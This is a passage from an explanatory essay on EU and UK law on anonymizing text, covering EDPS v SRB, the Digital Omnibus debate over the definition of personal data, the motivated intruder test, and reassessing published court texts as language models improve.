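The EU's highest court considered that question in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymized form. Several shareholders and creditors complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their data. The EDPS agreed, but a lower court annulled its decision.

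On September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice overturned the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. It held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it because the two are so closely linked. It also held that pseudonymized data is not personal data for everyone in every case. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the commenters, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte while remaining personal data for the SRB. But the SRB still had to tell the commenters about the recipients of their comments, because that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the commenters when it collected the comments.

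The ruling makes it very important who a publisher gives text to. A hospital that gives notes to one independent research team, with effective limits on access, can concentrate on whether that team, or anyone likely to obtain the notes from it, could identify the patients. A court that posts a judgment online has to consider everyone who might read it. The EDPB cites *OC v Commission*, in which the Court of Justice assessed a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists because press releases are meant for them. A published judgment should therefore be anonymized well enough that at least a journalist with a current language model and web search couldn't identify the people in it.

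The ruling is less helpful to a company that masks a customer's name before sending a letter to a hosted model. Under the EDPB's reading, when a firm processes data on a client's behalf, the data is personal for the firm if the client can identify the person. If the model provider works only on the company's instructions, the letter remains personal data for both, since the company knows who the customer is.

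### Proposals to change the European definition

In November 2025, shortly after the ruling, the European Commission proposed rewriting the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data under the GDPR* (Privacy World, 2026) quotes the proposed text, under which information would "not be personal for a given entity where that entity cannot identify" the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. This resembles the Court's view of pseudonymized data. But the Commission also wanted to stop information from becoming personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. The EDPB disagrees. It considers the data indirectly personal for the holder too if the holder is reasonably likely to pass it to such a recipient.

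In February 2026 the EDPB and EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it contradicted the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also wanted the law to define what personal data is instead of what it is not, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

EU governments sided with the regulators. The negotiating position they announced on October 21, 2026, keeps the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The position also adds wording on pseudonymization and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A working paper from the Council of the EU proposed a new Article 29a that would move the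 "reasonably likely" test from the GDPR's explanatory recitals into its binding articles.

When the governments announced their position, the European Parliament had not yet agreed on one, so final negotiations could not begin. The EDPB's guidance may also change, since public consultation on the draft ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

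### The motivated intruder

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) recommends that publishers imagine an attacker it calls the motivated intruder. According to *Data anonymisation*, by the law firm Boyes Turner, the ICO assumes that this intruder is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and uses investigative techniques such as questioning people who know the subject. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the ICO says that publishers can disregard a purely hypothetical chance of identification, and that they should consider stronger protection for a public release than for a controlled release to known recipients.

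Krčo and colleagues report that the ICO's 2025 guidance specifically requires publishers to consider the risk from language models. These models change what a reasonably competent person can do. An intruder investigating the Vermont note once had to think of searching for the medal and then read through the results, but can now paste the note into a model and ask it to do both.

Krčo and colleagues also describe a UK standard for health data, which requires that an attacker who knows every recorded attribute still be left with at least five possible people. This works for a table with columns for age, sex and region, but a free-text note has no fixed set of attributes. Age, occupation and state would leave many Vermont teachers as candidates, but the medal would narrow them to one.

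### The strict reading and the reply

Weitzenboeck and colleagues (2022) argued that a sufficiently strict reading of the GDPR makes useful anonymous text impossible. As Ochs and Habernal summarize the argument, the strict reading requires that nobody be able to link the anonymized document to any other document that contains personal information. But a court has to keep its original judgment, and anyone who holds the original can match it to the published version. To prevent that, the court would have to remove so much that the published text became useless. When Weitzenboeck and colleagues anonymized court documents to this standard, the text did become useless.

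Anonymized text can be matched to its original, as the word-comparison attack on European judgments showed. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the holder of the original counts as an attacker when judging whether the text is anonymous for any other reader.

Those who accept a low but real risk reply that the law never required identification to be impossible. IAPP's *Recital 26, the Digital Omnibus and why deidentification statements are becoming inevitable* argues that the GDPR test has always been whether identification is reasonably likely, given the cost, time and technology involved, and not whether someone with unlimited resources could achieve it. *EDPS v SRB* strengthens this reply. The redacted version is personal data for a court that holds the original, but not automatically for a reader who can't obtain the original. The strict argument is somewhat stronger where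 the law lets outsiders inspect the court's file, because the EDPB counts a legal right of access as a means reasonably likely to be used.

Ochs and Habernal go too far when they conclude that publishing a useful version would violate the GDPR. Text that fails the anonymity test is still personal data, so the publisher needs a legal basis for releasing it and must respect people's rights over it. A law requiring courts to publish their judgments could provide that basis. A court can therefore publish lawfully without guaranteeing anonymity, but it should not then call the text anonymous.

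Under the strict reading, a published court ruling might say only that a person sued an organization and won. Lawyers could not use it as a precedent, and the public could not check whether judges treat similar cases alike. German courts already publish very few of their rulings, and a stricter standard would give them another reason to hold rulings back. The Court of Justice's own decisions would probably fail the strict standard, because they use fictitious names but keep many of the facts.

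Accepting some risk keeps the rulings useful, but the people named in them bear that risk. Most may never be identified, as the large Swiss test suggests, but a defendant whose case was in the newspapers has much less protection. That person usually had no say in whether the ruling was published and gains little from a better-informed legal profession. The EDPB has good reason to insist that the risk be insignificant for every person in a collection, because an average across all rulings hides this difference.

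### When a safe text becomes identifiable

Suppose a court publishes the Skelby testimony with Joan Pettifer's details masked, when no realistic method can identify her. Two years later, a new model can identify her. Under the EDPB's draft guidance, the testimony becomes personal data again once the chance of identification is no longer insignificant. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, is then accountable for what happens to it. The court is responsible for the copy on its website, and a legal publisher that added the testimony to its own database is responsible for that copy.

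This doesn't necessarily make the original release unlawful. But when the court released the testimony, it had to consider reasonably foreseeable technology as well as the tools then available. Ochs and Habernal object that the GDPR's definition of anonymity ignores future attacks, but this requirement makes their objection only partly true. Nobody can foresee a particular attack, but a publisher releasing a file in 2026 can hardly claim that better models were unforeseeable.

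The EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice, but does not expect organizations that relied on its predecessor's 2014 guidance to repeat their assessments. The law firm Pinsent Masons says organizations in the UK must document their conclusion and review it as technology changes.

American hospitals have much less to reassess. A new model doesn't put listed identifiers back into a note, so a record that passed Safe Harbor ten years ago would normally still pass and remain outside HIPAA's privacy rules. An expert's conclusion can become outdated, so some experts certify data only for a limited period. Patients bear most of the risk that better models create for Safe Harbor records already in circulation.

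Even in Europe, Pettifer's protection depends on someone noticing that a model can now identify her. The court can take down its page, but each organization with a copy has to discover this for itself.
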